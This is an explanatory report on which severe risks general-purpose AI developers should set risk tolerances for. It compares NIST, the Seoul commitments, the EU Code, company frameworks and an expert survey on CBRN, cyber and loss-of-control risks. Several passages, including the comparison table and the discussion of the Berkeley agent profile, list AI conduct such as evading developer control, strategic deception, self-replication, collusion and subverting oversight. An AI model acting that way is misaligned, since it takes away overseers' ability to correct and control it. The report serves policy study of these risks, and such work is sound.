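# Which Severe Risks General-Purpose AI Developers Should Set Tolerances For, and When One Can Be Left Out

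## What is a risk tolerance, and who is being asked to set one?

General-purpose AI systems, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, learn patterns from large amounts of data and can then perform many different tasks, from drafting contracts to writing software. Governments and researchers increasingly ask the companies that develop these systems to state in advance how much severe risk they will accept. This limit is usually called a risk tolerance. For example, a company might set a maximum acceptable probability that someone uses its model to build a biological weapon, and hold the model back if the risk exceeds it.

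Risk has a fairly settled meaning in safety work. *Framing Risk* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines it as a combination of how probable an event is and how bad its consequences would be. Each part also matters separately. A one-in-10,000 chance of ten deaths and a one-in-a-million chance of a thousand deaths both come to an expected 0.001 deaths, but a regulator might accept the first and refuse the second.

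A risk tolerance is the highest level of a given risk that a developer, or society, will accept. Other industries have long had them, and *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives examples. In US aviation, failures that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is "unacceptable" above one in 10,000 per plant-year and "broadly acceptable" below one in a million.

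Koessler and colleagues call these limits risk thresholds and treat NIST's "risk tolerance" as another name for the same thing, though the match isn't quite exact. NIST means an organisation's readiness to bear a risk in order to achieve its objectives, which suits a firm risking its own money. The severe risks from AI fall mostly on people outside the company, so a definition based on the company's readiness leaves out the people most at risk. Koessler and colleagues deal only with harm to individuals, groups and society, and think regulators are ultimately the most legitimate actors to set the limit.

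### Tolerances, capability thresholds, tiers and red lines

In practice, AI developers mostly work with capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability at which further safeguards become necessary. A capability threshold is like the blood-alcohol limit for drivers, and a risk tolerance is like the legislators' underlying judgement about how many extra road deaths are too many. The law limits blood alcohol because police can measure it at the roadside, whereas they cannot measure a driver's probability of killing someone.

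Capability is an incomplete measure of risk, which also depends on how many people want to misuse a model, how competent they are, whether they can get access to it, and how well society has prepared. Koessler and colleagues observed in 2024 that companies setting capability thresholds mostly asked whether an ability could lead to large-scale harm, and paid less attention to how likely that was. Two years later, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) found that this was still the usual approach. According to the paper, this creates a practical problem, because safeguards are harder to justify and calibrate when they aren't tied to a concrete scenario of harm.

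The main reason not to rely on tolerances alone is that estimates of AI risk are still highly unreliable. A hard limit on estimated risk would also give companies a reason to underestimate it. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using both tolerances and capability thresholds. A company first defines its tolerance. It then builds a risk model, a map of the pathways that lead from a model's abilities to harm, and uses it to find the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the tolerance without added safeguards. That level becomes the capability threshold, which the company mainly relies on for everyday decisions.

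The tolerance is still useful in this arrangement, even though nobody checks a model against it directly. Without it, a company's thresholds for cyberattacks and for persuasion could look equally strict while allowing very different levels of risk. A company that decides what is acceptable only after seeing its test results also has a strong incentive to find those results acceptable.

A risk tier is a band of risk between limits. The UK nuclear figures create three such bands. In the middle one, between "broadly acceptable" and "unacceptable", operators must usually bring the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", which typically means adding safety measures until the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit. A red line is an outcome or a kind of conduct that a developer or government rules out altogether, such as a model helping anyone make a nerve agent,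 usually without any probability attached. The term is used loosely, though, and some evaluators draw their red lines at a measured level of capability, with a "yellow line" below as an early warning.

### Why a general-purpose system needs a list

An aircraft maker can largely work out which accidents to worry about from the aircraft's purpose. Established safety standards depend on this, so the maker first writes down the intended use, and the limits on harm apply within that use. NIST takes a similar view of AI, describing acceptable risk as "highly contextual and application and use-case specific".

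The developer of a general-purpose model cannot easily follow that advice, because the model has no single use to write down. A model that helps chemists develop medicines might also help terrorists develop toxins. Its capabilities depend on how people prompt it, which tools they connect to it and what further training they give it. Ziosi and colleagues conclude that decision-makers have to consider reasonably foreseeable misuses as well as intended uses, and report that most organisations do not list misuse scenarios systematically. Somebody therefore has to choose which harms to look for. If a harm is left out, nobody will test for it or set a tolerance for it.

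It is less obvious that the developer should choose the tolerance. NIST notes that developers often lack information about how others will use their systems, while companies that deploy a model may not realise that their use creates risks the developer did not anticipate. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025), from the University of California, Berkeley, offers the most workable answer. An organisation takes responsibility for the risk-management tasks where it has enough information or ability to act constructively, or substantially more than others in the supply chain. For biological weapons, that will usually be the developer, who can test the model before anyone else has it and change how it is trained. For mistakes in a hospital's triage software, it is more likely to be the hospital or its supplier.

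### Where the request came from

The idea that AI developers should set tolerances entered US guidance with NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from 2023. One of its steps, Map 1.5, reads in full: "Organizational risk tolerances are determined and documented." NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) places this step in the stage where an organisation works out a system's context, before it makes an initial decision on whether to go ahead. At a later step, the organisation has to show that the risk remaining after safeguards does not exceed the tolerance.

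NIST does not set the level of the tolerance, and says organisations should define a "reasonable" one where no established guidelines exist. It is firmer about catastrophic risks, saying that where they are present, development and deployment should stop in a safe manner until the organisation can manage them. But on the wording of Map 1.5 alone, a developer could complete the step by documenting a tolerance for privacy breaches and writing nothing about weapons.

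NIST is now revising the framework. According to NIST's *AI RMF 1.0* page (2023, since updated), the White House told the agency in July 2025 to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. These changes don't affect the tolerance step, but removing misinformation affects which harms users of the guide will think to look for.

The request became international in May 2024, when sixteen companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and China's Zhipu.ai, agreed to voluntary commitments at the AI summit in Seoul. The UK Government published these as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), and more signatories had joined by February 2025. The full text, archived by AGORA (2024), applies to "frontier AI", meaning general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. Signatories agreed to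 set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable", to explain how they chose them, and to give specific examples of what would cross them. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model at all if no safeguard can keep its risks below the thresholds.

The Seoul commitments are a strong promise, but they let each signatory choose how to define its thresholds. It may use estimates of risk, model capabilities, the safeguards in place or the setting in which people use the model, as long as it is possible to tell whether a model has breached the thresholds. A company can therefore keep the commitments without stating a tolerance in terms of probability and severity. The commitments also do not list the risks that count as severe. Governments took up part of that task at the same summit. The UK Government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe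 AI risks* announced that 27 nations had agreed to develop shared risk thresholds, with biological and chemical weapons among the examples.

Because the Seoul wording does not list the risks that count as "intolerable", it is compatible with both narrow and broad readings. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025), from another Berkeley group, widened its scope within three months while the Seoul wording stayed the same. The November 2024 draft covered only malicious use of dangerous capabilities. The February 2025 version, revised after workshops and written feedback, also covered harms such as large-scale discrimination and economic disruption.

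Barrett and colleagues published their own profile, version 1.1, in January 2025, adapting the NIST framework to general-purpose models. Tolerance-setting is one entry among many in the NIST framework, but Barrett and colleagues include it in the short set of steps they consider the minimum for anyone using their profile. They also ask for more than NIST does. They say a developer's policy should prevent any risk that carries a substantial probability of severe or catastrophic outcomes without adequate safeguards. The limits may be numerical, qualitative or both, but they should reflect widely shared notions of unacceptable risk as well as the company's own appetite for risk. For models that might turn out to have unexpected abilities, Barrett and colleagues suggest a margin of safety between the worst plausible failure and the limit, as engineers leave in other fields. In one of their examples,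 a developer should not build or release an AI agent (a system that acts on its own over many steps) if it can cause physical or psychological harm, has a substantial chance of departing from what people intended, and nobody can yet adequately prevent or detect such departures.

Version 1.1 appears to be the latest edition of the general profile, although *Policy Lab helps craft new standards on AI risks, ethics*, from CITRIS, a University of California research institute involved in the work, introduced it as the "first annual update". The Berkeley centre later added a separate profile for AI agents, in February 2026 according to PPC Land's *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight* (2026). It brings in hazards that matter most once a system can act by itself, such as subverting human oversight, copying itself and colluding with other agents. Stanford Law School's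 commentary on the profile, *Kill Switches Don’t Work If the Agent Writes the Policy* (2026), accepts that these risks are real but objects that the proposed controls assume the absence of the condition they are meant to address.

In the European Union, the request is backed by law. The EU's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose models, and heavier ones on providers of models "with systemic risk", which include models whose training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a guide to meeting those duties. It binds only the providers that sign it, and others may show compliance by different means (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). Under the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), adherence is not conclusive evidence that a provider has complied with the Act. The duties took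 effect for new models on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission is due to begin enforcing them a year later. Signatories whose models carry systemic risk must always assess four specified risks. This makes the Code an example of a minimum list, which is a set of severe risk categories that every developer in scope must address, whatever else it adds.

Companies give their own answers in safety frameworks, which are published policies on how they identify, measure and limit severe risks from their models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each published one by mid-2024, and the Seoul signatories promised to publish theirs by the next summit, in France. Developers revise these documents often, so any claim about what a company tolerates applies only to a particular version.

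The documents do not always separate three questions. The first is scope, meaning which risks are on the list, and it determines what a developer has to look for. The second is how much of a listed risk is tolerable. This is a value judgement, so two people who agree on every fact may still differ. The third is which developers may leave a listed risk out, and the answer depends, or should depend, on a fact about the particular system. For example, a small model that struggles with school chemistry probably cannot help anyone make a nerve agent. A developer that documents this and sets no tolerance for chemical weapons has made an exclusion. A developer that drops the same category because it considers the risk small enough to accept has set a tolerance, and should have to state it.

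## Should every developer have to cover the same list of severe risks?

A shared list would set which risks every developer has to address, but not how much of each risk is acceptable. Food safety already works roughly like this. The Codex Alimentarius, a collection of standards that two United Nations agencies established, outlines the risks countries should address, and countries use it to develop their own limits. *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, by Behrens and Özcan, includes the Codex in a comparison of AI with four older industries.

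There are five main arguments for having every AI developer cover the same list of severe risks. Some of them show only that developers should publish their limits, which each company could do with a different list.

### Every developer already has a tolerance

A company that releases a model accepts some level of risk, whether or not it says so. Koessler and colleagues give the example of a release that raises the risk of someone acquiring a biological weapon by 0.01%.

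Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* how a company can end up with a risk tolerance it never stated. How dangerous the model's abilities are, how well the safeguards work and how much risk the company tolerates are linked, so settling any two determines the third. Suppose a model can guide a novice through most of the steps of making a toxin, and its filters stop 95 of every 100 attempts to get that help. If the company releases the model, it accepts the risk from the other five. Most outsiders can't tell how large that risk is without the company's test results and its account of how attempts turn into attacks.

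*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) makes the same criticism of a framework that promises to bring risk to an "appropriate" or "acceptable" level without defining either word. The developer had pointed out that the science of AI risk assessment is still young. The paper accepts this but argues that the developer will operate with some tolerance anyway, so it should state the one it currently uses.

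This is a good reason to make developers state their tolerances, but a weaker reason for a shared list, because each developer could state tolerances for whichever risks it chose. It also applies to the risks a company omits, though. A company with no policy on cyberattacks still tolerates whatever level of cyberattack risk its other safeguards happen to leave.

Limits stated in a common unit, such as expected deaths, also help a company spread its safety spending consistently across risks, although Koessler and colleagues admit that good estimates would allow this even without a limit. The limit adds a rule for acting on the estimate. It also leaves companies free to look for cheaper or better safeguards, since a regulator would set only the acceptable outcome. The drawback is that the regulator then has to check each company's estimates, and may have to produce its own.

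### Leaving out the awkward category

A developer that chooses its own risk categories can leave out the one on which it would do worst. The incentive to do so is obvious, but there is less evidence that companies act on it.

The clearest recent case is Anthropic's treatment of cyberattacks. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compared the cyber thresholds of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. In version 2.2 of its framework, Anthropic warned that the ability to automate sophisticated attacks could pose serious risks, but left the threshold undecided. It dropped the category in version 3.0, from February 2026. Anthropic kept testing its models' cyber abilities, but under that version no result committed it to adding safeguards. Google DeepMind and OpenAI each had a cyber threshold in their frameworks.

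The comparison doesn't show that Anthropic dropped the category because it expected to do badly. The company had already said that it didn't know where to draw the line, which explains the decision at least as well. With a mandatory list, nobody would have to guess at the motive, because the company would have to set a limit or explain why its models couldn't pose the risk.

Competition can push even a well-meaning company towards a shorter list of risks. Anterola and colleagues argue that if one company adopts weaker or less verifiable conditions, the others come under pressure to match it. The companies partly agree, with Anthropic calling safety "a collective action problem" and Google DeepMind saying that its own framework will effectively reduce risk to society only if all relevant organisations provide similar protection. A common minimum would relieve some of this pressure, but Anterola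 and colleagues note that breaches would have no credible consequences without an enforcement mechanism.

Companies have, however, converged a good deal voluntarily. By November 2025, at least 12 had published or announced safety frameworks, according to *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), an update to an international scientific review. Most frameworks concentrated on CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous behaviour by AI models. A mandatory list would therefore change little for these three risks, except to stop companies from dropping one later. It would matter more for risks that only some companies cover.

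### Risks add up across companies

In *Risk Tiers*, Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025) centre their case for standardisation on the fact that people are exposed to every company's models at once. They argue that companies' divergent and sometimes incompatible methods have allowed useful experimentation, but have also made it hard to see the total risk or how much each company contributes. Their memo followed an Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative meeting of experts from government, industry, academia and civil society.

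Campos and colleagues suggest, as an example of a tolerance, no more than a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. They intend a tolerance to cover the total risk that society accepts from AI. If ten companies each treated the 10% as their own allowance and used all of it, the chance of at least one such attack would be about 65% a year, assuming the risks were independent. The real total would probably be lower, because the same attackers would appear in several companies' estimates, but nobody can work out how much lower unless the companies have estimated the same risk.

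Rocket launches are a precedent for adding risks up. The US aerospace industry used to have separate limits of 30 in a million for explosive debris, toxic release and blast pressure. Koessler and colleagues describe how a single limit of one in 10,000 for all three combined replaced them, which left the total almost unchanged. The conversion was simple because the industry already used the same categories and unit.

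The Oxford memo's remedy is a standard set of risk tiers, with safeguards for each that companies agree on in advance. The tiers might run from "acceptable" through "risky" and "dangerous" to "unacceptable". In one illustration, a 1% chance of serious harm is acceptable and a 5% chance is not. Developers would use probabilities and severities where they can measure them, representative scenarios where they can't, and capability levels as a last resort. They would also leave a margin for error that grows with the danger. Caputo and colleagues don't propose a fixed list of risks, and they regard the set of possible harms as open. But two companies' tiers are comparable only if they apply to the same risk, so the proposal seems to need at least a common core of risks.

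Using the same risk categories would not be enough to add up risk across developers. Many companies assess marginal risk, meaning the extra risk a model adds to some baseline, and Ziosi and colleagues found that they choose different baselines. Some compare a new model with human performance, and others with their own last model or a competitor's. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) warns that many small increases can add up to a large one unless companies or regulators first set a stable limit to compare them with. Koessler and colleagues warn that if companies include competitors' expected models in the baseline, each might behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

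Adding up different kinds of risk is harder still. Ziosi and colleagues found that companies often don't explain in their frameworks how they combine separate risks into a judgement about the whole model. Deaths, economic losses and violations of rights have no obvious common unit, and it is unclear whether one unacceptable risk should be enough to rule a model out. So the argument from adding up risks works best within a single category, such as the total risk of biological attack from all companies' models.

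### Spotting a weakened promise

Developers don't always announce changes to their frameworks. *Silent Revision* (2026) measures undisclosed changes by comparing earlier and later wording. In one example, a threshold for AI-accelerated research first applied to a model that "can or has been used" to speed up AI development substantially. The later version covers only a model that "has been used" this way, so a model with the ability no longer crosses the threshold until somebody has used it. In another example, a developer had said it would not release a high-risk model externally, but the later version allows deployment if safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or below.

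The second change may be perfectly reasonable. The value of a stated commitment is that outsiders can see the change and argue about it.

But outsiders could make these comparisons without a shared list, because the developers had published their earlier versions. With a shared list, a developer that removed a whole category would be breaking a common rule, not just editing its own document. The list would not address subtler changes, though, and both examples above would pass a check that covered only whether the category was still there. To catch them, a reader needs the old wording of the limit, so this argument supports publishing tolerances more than it supports common categories.

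### Waiting for accidents

Other industries often wrote their safety rules after disasters. The United States introduced safety procedures for federally owned dams in 1978, after several major dam failures that decade, including the Teton Dam's in 1976. Behrens and Özcan argue that AI developers and governments shouldn't wait for a disaster, because AI could cause large-scale harm that is hard to predict, can't be reversed and can cross borders. They also point out that in nuclear power, the regulator decides what is acceptable and every operator in the country must meet the same requirements. Those requirements still vary between countries, and the French limit on the risk of reactor failure is ten times stricter than the American one.

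The case for acting before an accident is stronger for some risks than for others. Caputo and colleagues expect AI to cause minor cyber harms before major ones, because attackers will be able to exploit weak systems before well-defended ones. Existing reporting systems should pick up many of these attacks, which would give society some warning. An engineered pandemic or loss of control might come with no such warning.

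Irreversibility also does little to narrow the list, since almost any imaginable catastrophe is irreversible. Koessler and colleagues argue that regulators could specify which effects count, much as courts already do in tort and criminal law, where causing a harm is not enough to make someone liable. They are responding to critics who sometimes compare AI models to electricity, which has so many uses that nobody could foresee all the consequences or fairly hold the supplier responsible for them. They think limits on AI developers are especially justified where a single event could cause large-scale harm and no company further down the supply chain could be held accountable instead. That would exclude many risks, including job losses, but keep those for which waiting is most dangerous.

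### What 166 experts thought

Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, report the first survey on this subject. The researchers came from the Centre for the Governance of AI, the University of Oxford and the OECD. In September and October 2024 they invited 268 members of the OECD's network of AI experts and 111 AI researchers from outside it. Of these 379 people, 166 responded, rating 98 statements on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Every question was optional, and fewer than 120 people answered each of the later ones.

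Respondents agreed that different types of harm should have different risk thresholds, with an average score of 1.22, and disagreed with having a single threshold for unacceptable risks (−0.67). The first result is limited support for a list of risks. The statement's examples of different harms were deaths and economic damage, so someone could agree with it and still want one limit on deaths from all causes. Respondents' agreement that different types of capabilities should have different thresholds (1.06) is more relevant. None of the 98 statements addressed whether all developers should cover the same risks. The closest was that different countries should set their thresholds in similar ways, which scored 1.14.

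Opinion was clearer on who should set the thresholds.

| Who should set thresholds | Average score |
|---|---|
| Panels that include governments, companies, academia, civil society and affected people | 1.08 |
| Governments and AI companies together | −0.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| AI companies for now, governments eventually | −1.03 |
| AI companies alone | −1.43 |

The least popular of the 98 statements was that the job should be left to AI companies alone. The second most popular was that conflicts of interest can influence the process (1.54). About a fifth of the respondents who gave their sector worked in the private sector. The preference for panels is also in slight tension with the Oxford memo, which leaves it to governments and public deliberation to decide how much risk society accepts.

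Schuett and colleagues warn that they never directly asked whether thresholds are appropriate, or for which problems, so the survey may have implied that thresholds are desirable. Some respondents did doubt that thresholds were the right tool. The results are therefore better evidence about how thresholds should work, if governments want them, than about whether to have them. The low score for companies acting alone is less affected, since respondents could compare that option with four alternatives.

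### Can anyone estimate these risks well enough?

Koessler and colleagues give several reasons why estimates of AI risk are unreliable. There have been few incidents to learn from, and the worst outcomes may be rare or unforeseen. The relevant knowledge is also split between companies, which know what their models can do and how people use them, and governments, which have intelligence on attackers and society's weak points. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) notes that the EU AI Act, California's SB 53 and the Seoul commitments all call for risk assessments but leave the methods largely undefined.

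Anterola and colleagues try to estimate how much damage AI adds each year through different types of attack. For each type, they multiply the number of attempts a year by the probability that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a success, then subtract the damage that would occur without AI. For cyberattacks, they start from an estimate that global damage without AI is about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They treat the $16.6 billion in losses reported to the FBI in 2024 as a lower bound. Many of the other inputs are their own illustrative assumptions. For biological attacks, they found the evidence too thin to support any figure.

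This is a serious problem for setting precise tolerances, but less of one for a shared list. A company that can't estimate the risk of a biological attack still has to decide whether to release its model. Campos and colleagues suggest describing the harm as a scenario and putting a number only on its probability. Respondents to the survey also seem to have wanted limits to inform decisions without settling them. They strongly agreed that companies should look harder at a system that exceeds a risk threshold (1.49), but were neutral on average about whether exceeding one should automatically block release.

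Koessler and colleagues suggest splitting each risk estimate among several assessors to make it harder for companies to understate their risks. One assessor might estimate how much a model helps an attacker think of a biological weapon, and others how much it helps with acquiring the agent, producing more of it, formulating it and releasing it. No single assessor could then easily manipulate the overall estimate. They also suggest bringing in outside assessors and having regulators verify the results.

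### What a list leaves out

A list can make people think they have covered every risk. Ziosi and colleagues report this worry about risk taxonomies generally. Caputo and colleagues expect advanced AI to bring risks that nobody has yet anticipated.

The usual answer is to add an open-ended search. Campos and colleagues want developers and outside experts to do red teaming (deliberately trying to make a system cause harm) without limiting themselves to known categories of risk. Their example is a model's ability to read very long inputs. An assessor might check only whether a model had learned dangerous biology during training, and overlook that a user could supply the technical material in the conversation. This is a good example of a new route to a risk already on most lists, but it doesn't show that red teaming would find a category nobody had thought of.

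Capability thresholds work poorly for harms that are already happening, such as discrimination and damage to people's rights, because these don't show up in a model's performance alone. Koessler and colleagues say that regulators shouldn't neglect such harms just because they are hard to measure, but people disagree about whether they belong on the same list as weapons. Companies had already concentrated on a few catastrophic risks in their voluntary frameworks, so a mandatory list can't have started the neglect, though it could make that choice harder to undo.

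A common list could also give every developer the same blind spots. When companies choose their own categories, one may notice a risk that the others have missed. Companies can add to a minimum list, but some will treat the minimum as all they need to do. Shared tests may be more dangerous than shared categories. Anterola and colleagues want a common measurement procedure as well as a common minimum, so that outsiders can compare companies. If that procedure fails to detect a dangerous ability in one company's model, it could easily miss it in everyone's. Using several different tests for each category would reduce this danger but make companies somewhat harder to compare.

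### Box-ticking and small developers

A company could respond to a mandatory list by writing a vague paragraph under each heading, or by defining a category so narrowly that its own model falls outside it. Ziosi and colleagues report that AI classification schemes are open to this kind of gaming, and survey respondents agreed that thresholds can suffer from Goodhart's law (1.20), the tendency of a measure to stop being useful once people treat it as a target. Companies have also kept voluntary commitments inconsistently, according to a study described in *International AI Safety Report 2025*. They did best on marking AI-generated content, for example with watermarks, and worst on protecting their models from theft.

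The objection holds for a list that nobody checks. The most popular statement in the survey was that outsiders should be able to verify whether a system has crossed a threshold (1.56). Caputo and colleagues think outside auditors and government mandates would make companies less likely to cut corners, but wouldn't solve the problem. They expect the pressure to cut corners to be strongest for the most advanced systems, which also present the most risk.

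Covering the full list could be too expensive for start-ups, which can't employ specialists in biology, cybersecurity and other relevant fields as large companies can. Even so, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) advises against basing rules on a developer's size, for example by exempting small companies. Small organisations can build influential and potentially risky models, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did, and a size rule might also cover large firms from other industries that are only experimenting with AI. The report treats the amount of computation used to train a model as a more promising basis for rules, although this doesn't show how widely people will use the model and regulators may have to update the threshold often.

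A shared list could save small developers some work. If everyone covers the same categories, they can reuse risk models and tests that others have published, and governments can supply information about attackers once for the whole industry. Campos and colleagues add that a developer can do much of the preparation, including working out the likely routes to harm and setting its tolerances, before it finishes training a model. The remaining work falls mainly on developers of modest models, who would have to show that they can leave out risks their models probably don't pose.

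## Which severe risks appear on nearly every list?

CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control appear on almost every list of severe AI risks, whether governments, companies or academics wrote it. The definitions differ, though, and an incident that counts on one list sometimes wouldn't count on another.

The table below compares six lists. The EU's four specified risks come from the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the Code of Practice that covers models with systemic risk. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes three areas on which the Forum's members (then Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) were coming to agree. Raman and colleagues, at Berkeley, chose eight categories and stressed that the list was not exhaustive.

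Two of the lists are legal definitions of "catastrophic risk". The first is in California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, and AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text. The second is in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which repeats California's definition almost word for word. Governor Kathy Hochul signed this final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's note *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

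The Chinese list comes from Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), which applies a framework the lab wrote with Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation.

| List | Weapons | Cyberattacks | Loss of control | Other entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code, European Commission | CBRN "attacks or accidents" | "Large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks" | "Humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" | Harmful manipulation |
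| Raman and colleagues | CBRN weapons | Cyber attacks | Model autonomy ("loss of human oversight"); deception | Persuasion and manipulation; toxicity; discrimination; socioeconomic disruption |
| Frontier Model Forum | CBRN threats | Advanced cyber threats | Advanced autonomous behavior threats | None |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | "Expert-level assistance in the creation or release" of a CBRN weapon | A cyberattack "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" | "Evading the control of its frontier developer or user" | Murder, assault, extortion or theft by a model without meaningful oversight |
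| Shanghai AI Lab | Biological and chemical risks | Cyber offense | Uncontrolled autonomous AI R&D; strategic deception and scheming; self-replication | Persuasion and manipulation; collusion |

Some of these entries are harms and others are abilities. A model that copies itself to another computer has not yet hurt anyone, and the EU Code treats self-replication as a source of loss of control rather than a separate risk. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) explains the overlap by describing certain capabilities as precursors to risks, which is why companies test for them.

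The Forum's members also agreed less fully than the table suggests. In June 2025, each member's framework covered at least two of the three domains, but not necessarily all three. Later company documents come closer to the full set. Version 2 of Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* defines catastrophic outcomes for cybersecurity, chemical and biological risks, and loss of control. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has risk tiers for all four of the EU's specified risks.

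The lists were not written independently, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it might seem. The EU's drafters took "international approaches" into account, New York copied California's list, and the Shanghai researchers cite Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The reasons for including each risk therefore matter more than the number of lists it appears on.

### CBRN weapons

The EU definition covers any model that enables a CBRN attack or accident by significantly lowering the barriers for malicious actors or significantly increasing the harm they could do. It applies at every stage, from designing a weapon to acquiring the materials for it and using it. California and New York count only expert-level help with creating or releasing a weapon. This leaves out accidents, such as a legitimate laboratory following a model's bad advice and letting a pathogen escape. It is unclear whether help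 with buying controlled materials would count.

Both states exclude information that people can already find in substantially similar form from a source "other than a foundation model" (a broadly trained model that people can adapt to many tasks). A developer can therefore defend its model's answer by citing a textbook or a website, but not by showing that a competitor's model gives the same answer. This avoids part of the baseline problem that Koessler and colleagues identified, where each company measures its own risk against its rivals' models.

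A model could increase the danger by helping someone with little training make a known agent, or by helping an expert make a new one. The Frontier Model Forum reports that developers focus particularly on people with few resources gaining abilities that only a small number of well-resourced groups had before. That focus makes sense if the main worry is how many people could attempt an attack, but expert help matters more if the worry is how bad the worst attack could be.

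Troubleshooting is often a bigger obstacle for a novice than a lack of facts. Laboratory procedures fail for reasons that the written instructions don't mention, and a beginner may not know which step went wrong. Shanghai AI Lab therefore tested whether models could find errors in biological protocols, a skill that its researchers think could significantly lower the technical barriers to complex biological weapons. The lab also tested what models knew about hazardous biology and chemistry, and how often the models refused to share it.

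The Chinese government's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, from September 2025, warns that extremists could also get weapons knowledge through retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents and uses them in its answers. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes the framework as perhaps the government's most detailed acknowledgement that training a modern AI model inevitably brings in knowledge with both peaceful and military uses. The framework proposes keeping sensitive data out of training, among other countermeasures, but that wouldn't do much about retrieval, since the model could read the missing material when it answers.

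Biological weapons account for most of this category's severity. A contagious agent can spread far beyond its release site, and the release can't be undone. Chemical and radiological attacks mostly harm people nearby, and a nuclear weapon needs material that no model can supply. Meta and the Shanghai researchers both leave out radiological and nuclear risks, so biological and chemical weapons are the only CBRN risks these lists share.

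Raman and colleagues accept that a novice's access to weapons knowledge might be tolerable if the novice had almost no chance of obtaining the materials. They recommend a conservative limit anyway, because nobody has reliable estimates of that chance.

The July 2025 tests covered 18 current models from Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI. The researchers couldn't rule out that most had reached the "yellow zone" for biological and chemical risks, in which a developer should strengthen its safeguards and control who gets access. None had reached the red zone, where development or deployment should stop. This result doesn't show that a novice could make a weapon, and the researchers wanted detailed threat modelling (working out how particular attackers might use a model) before they claimed more.

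More recent evidence points towards greater risk. Concordia AI's monitor covers models from 15 leading developers, and *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* lists the monitor's four domains as cyber offence, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. In August 2026 the newsletter AI Safety in China reported that the monitor's risk indices had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold. Such an index can show a trend across models, but it doesn't estimate how likely an attack is.

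### Cyber offence

The EU Code covers models that enable "large-scale sophisticated" cyberattacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure such as power grids. Its examples of how they could do so include finding vulnerabilities automatically, writing code to exploit them, using that code in an operation, and increasing the number of attacks.

The American definitions are much narrower, because a cyberattack counts only if the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight. Suppose a criminal uses a model to write malware and then personally directs an attack that shuts down a hospital network. The EU definition could cover this, but the cyber part of SB 53 probably would not, however much damage resulted. California's legislators seem to have intended something broader, because their opening findings mention "artificial intelligence-enabled hacking" without requiring the AI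 to act alone.

An attacker usually has to find a weakness, write an exploit, get into a network, move between machines and then steal or disable something. Few people can do all of this, so attackers have had to choose their targets. A model can help with any of the steps, and an agent that can carry out several in sequence lets one person attack many targets at once. Shanghai AI Lab tested models on capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a server and find hidden text. In a second test, the models had to analyse a vulnerability and write a working exploit for it on their own.

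Cyberattacks can cause severe harm because many organisations depend on the same software and infrastructure. A newly discovered flaw in a common program may expose all its users before anyone can fix it. The Frontier Model Forum warns that AI-assisted attacks could hit several critical systems at once and disrupt essential services. Most deaths would probably be indirect, for example because ambulances couldn't be sent or a hospital lost power.

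None of the 18 models tested by July 2025 crossed even the yellow line for cyber offence, although newer models tended to have lower safety scores in this area than older ones. Test results like these go out of date quickly. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) reassessed cyber offence in the February 2026 version of the Shanghai report, citing rapid gains in models' general abilities and the spread of AI agents.

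Companies broadly accept that cyber offence belongs on the list. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), every member's framework identifies advanced cyber threats as a key risk. The paper came out in February, the same month Anthropic published a framework that no longer had a cyber threshold. The Forum may have been referring to Anthropic's previous version, or counting any framework that discussed the risk.

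### Loss of control

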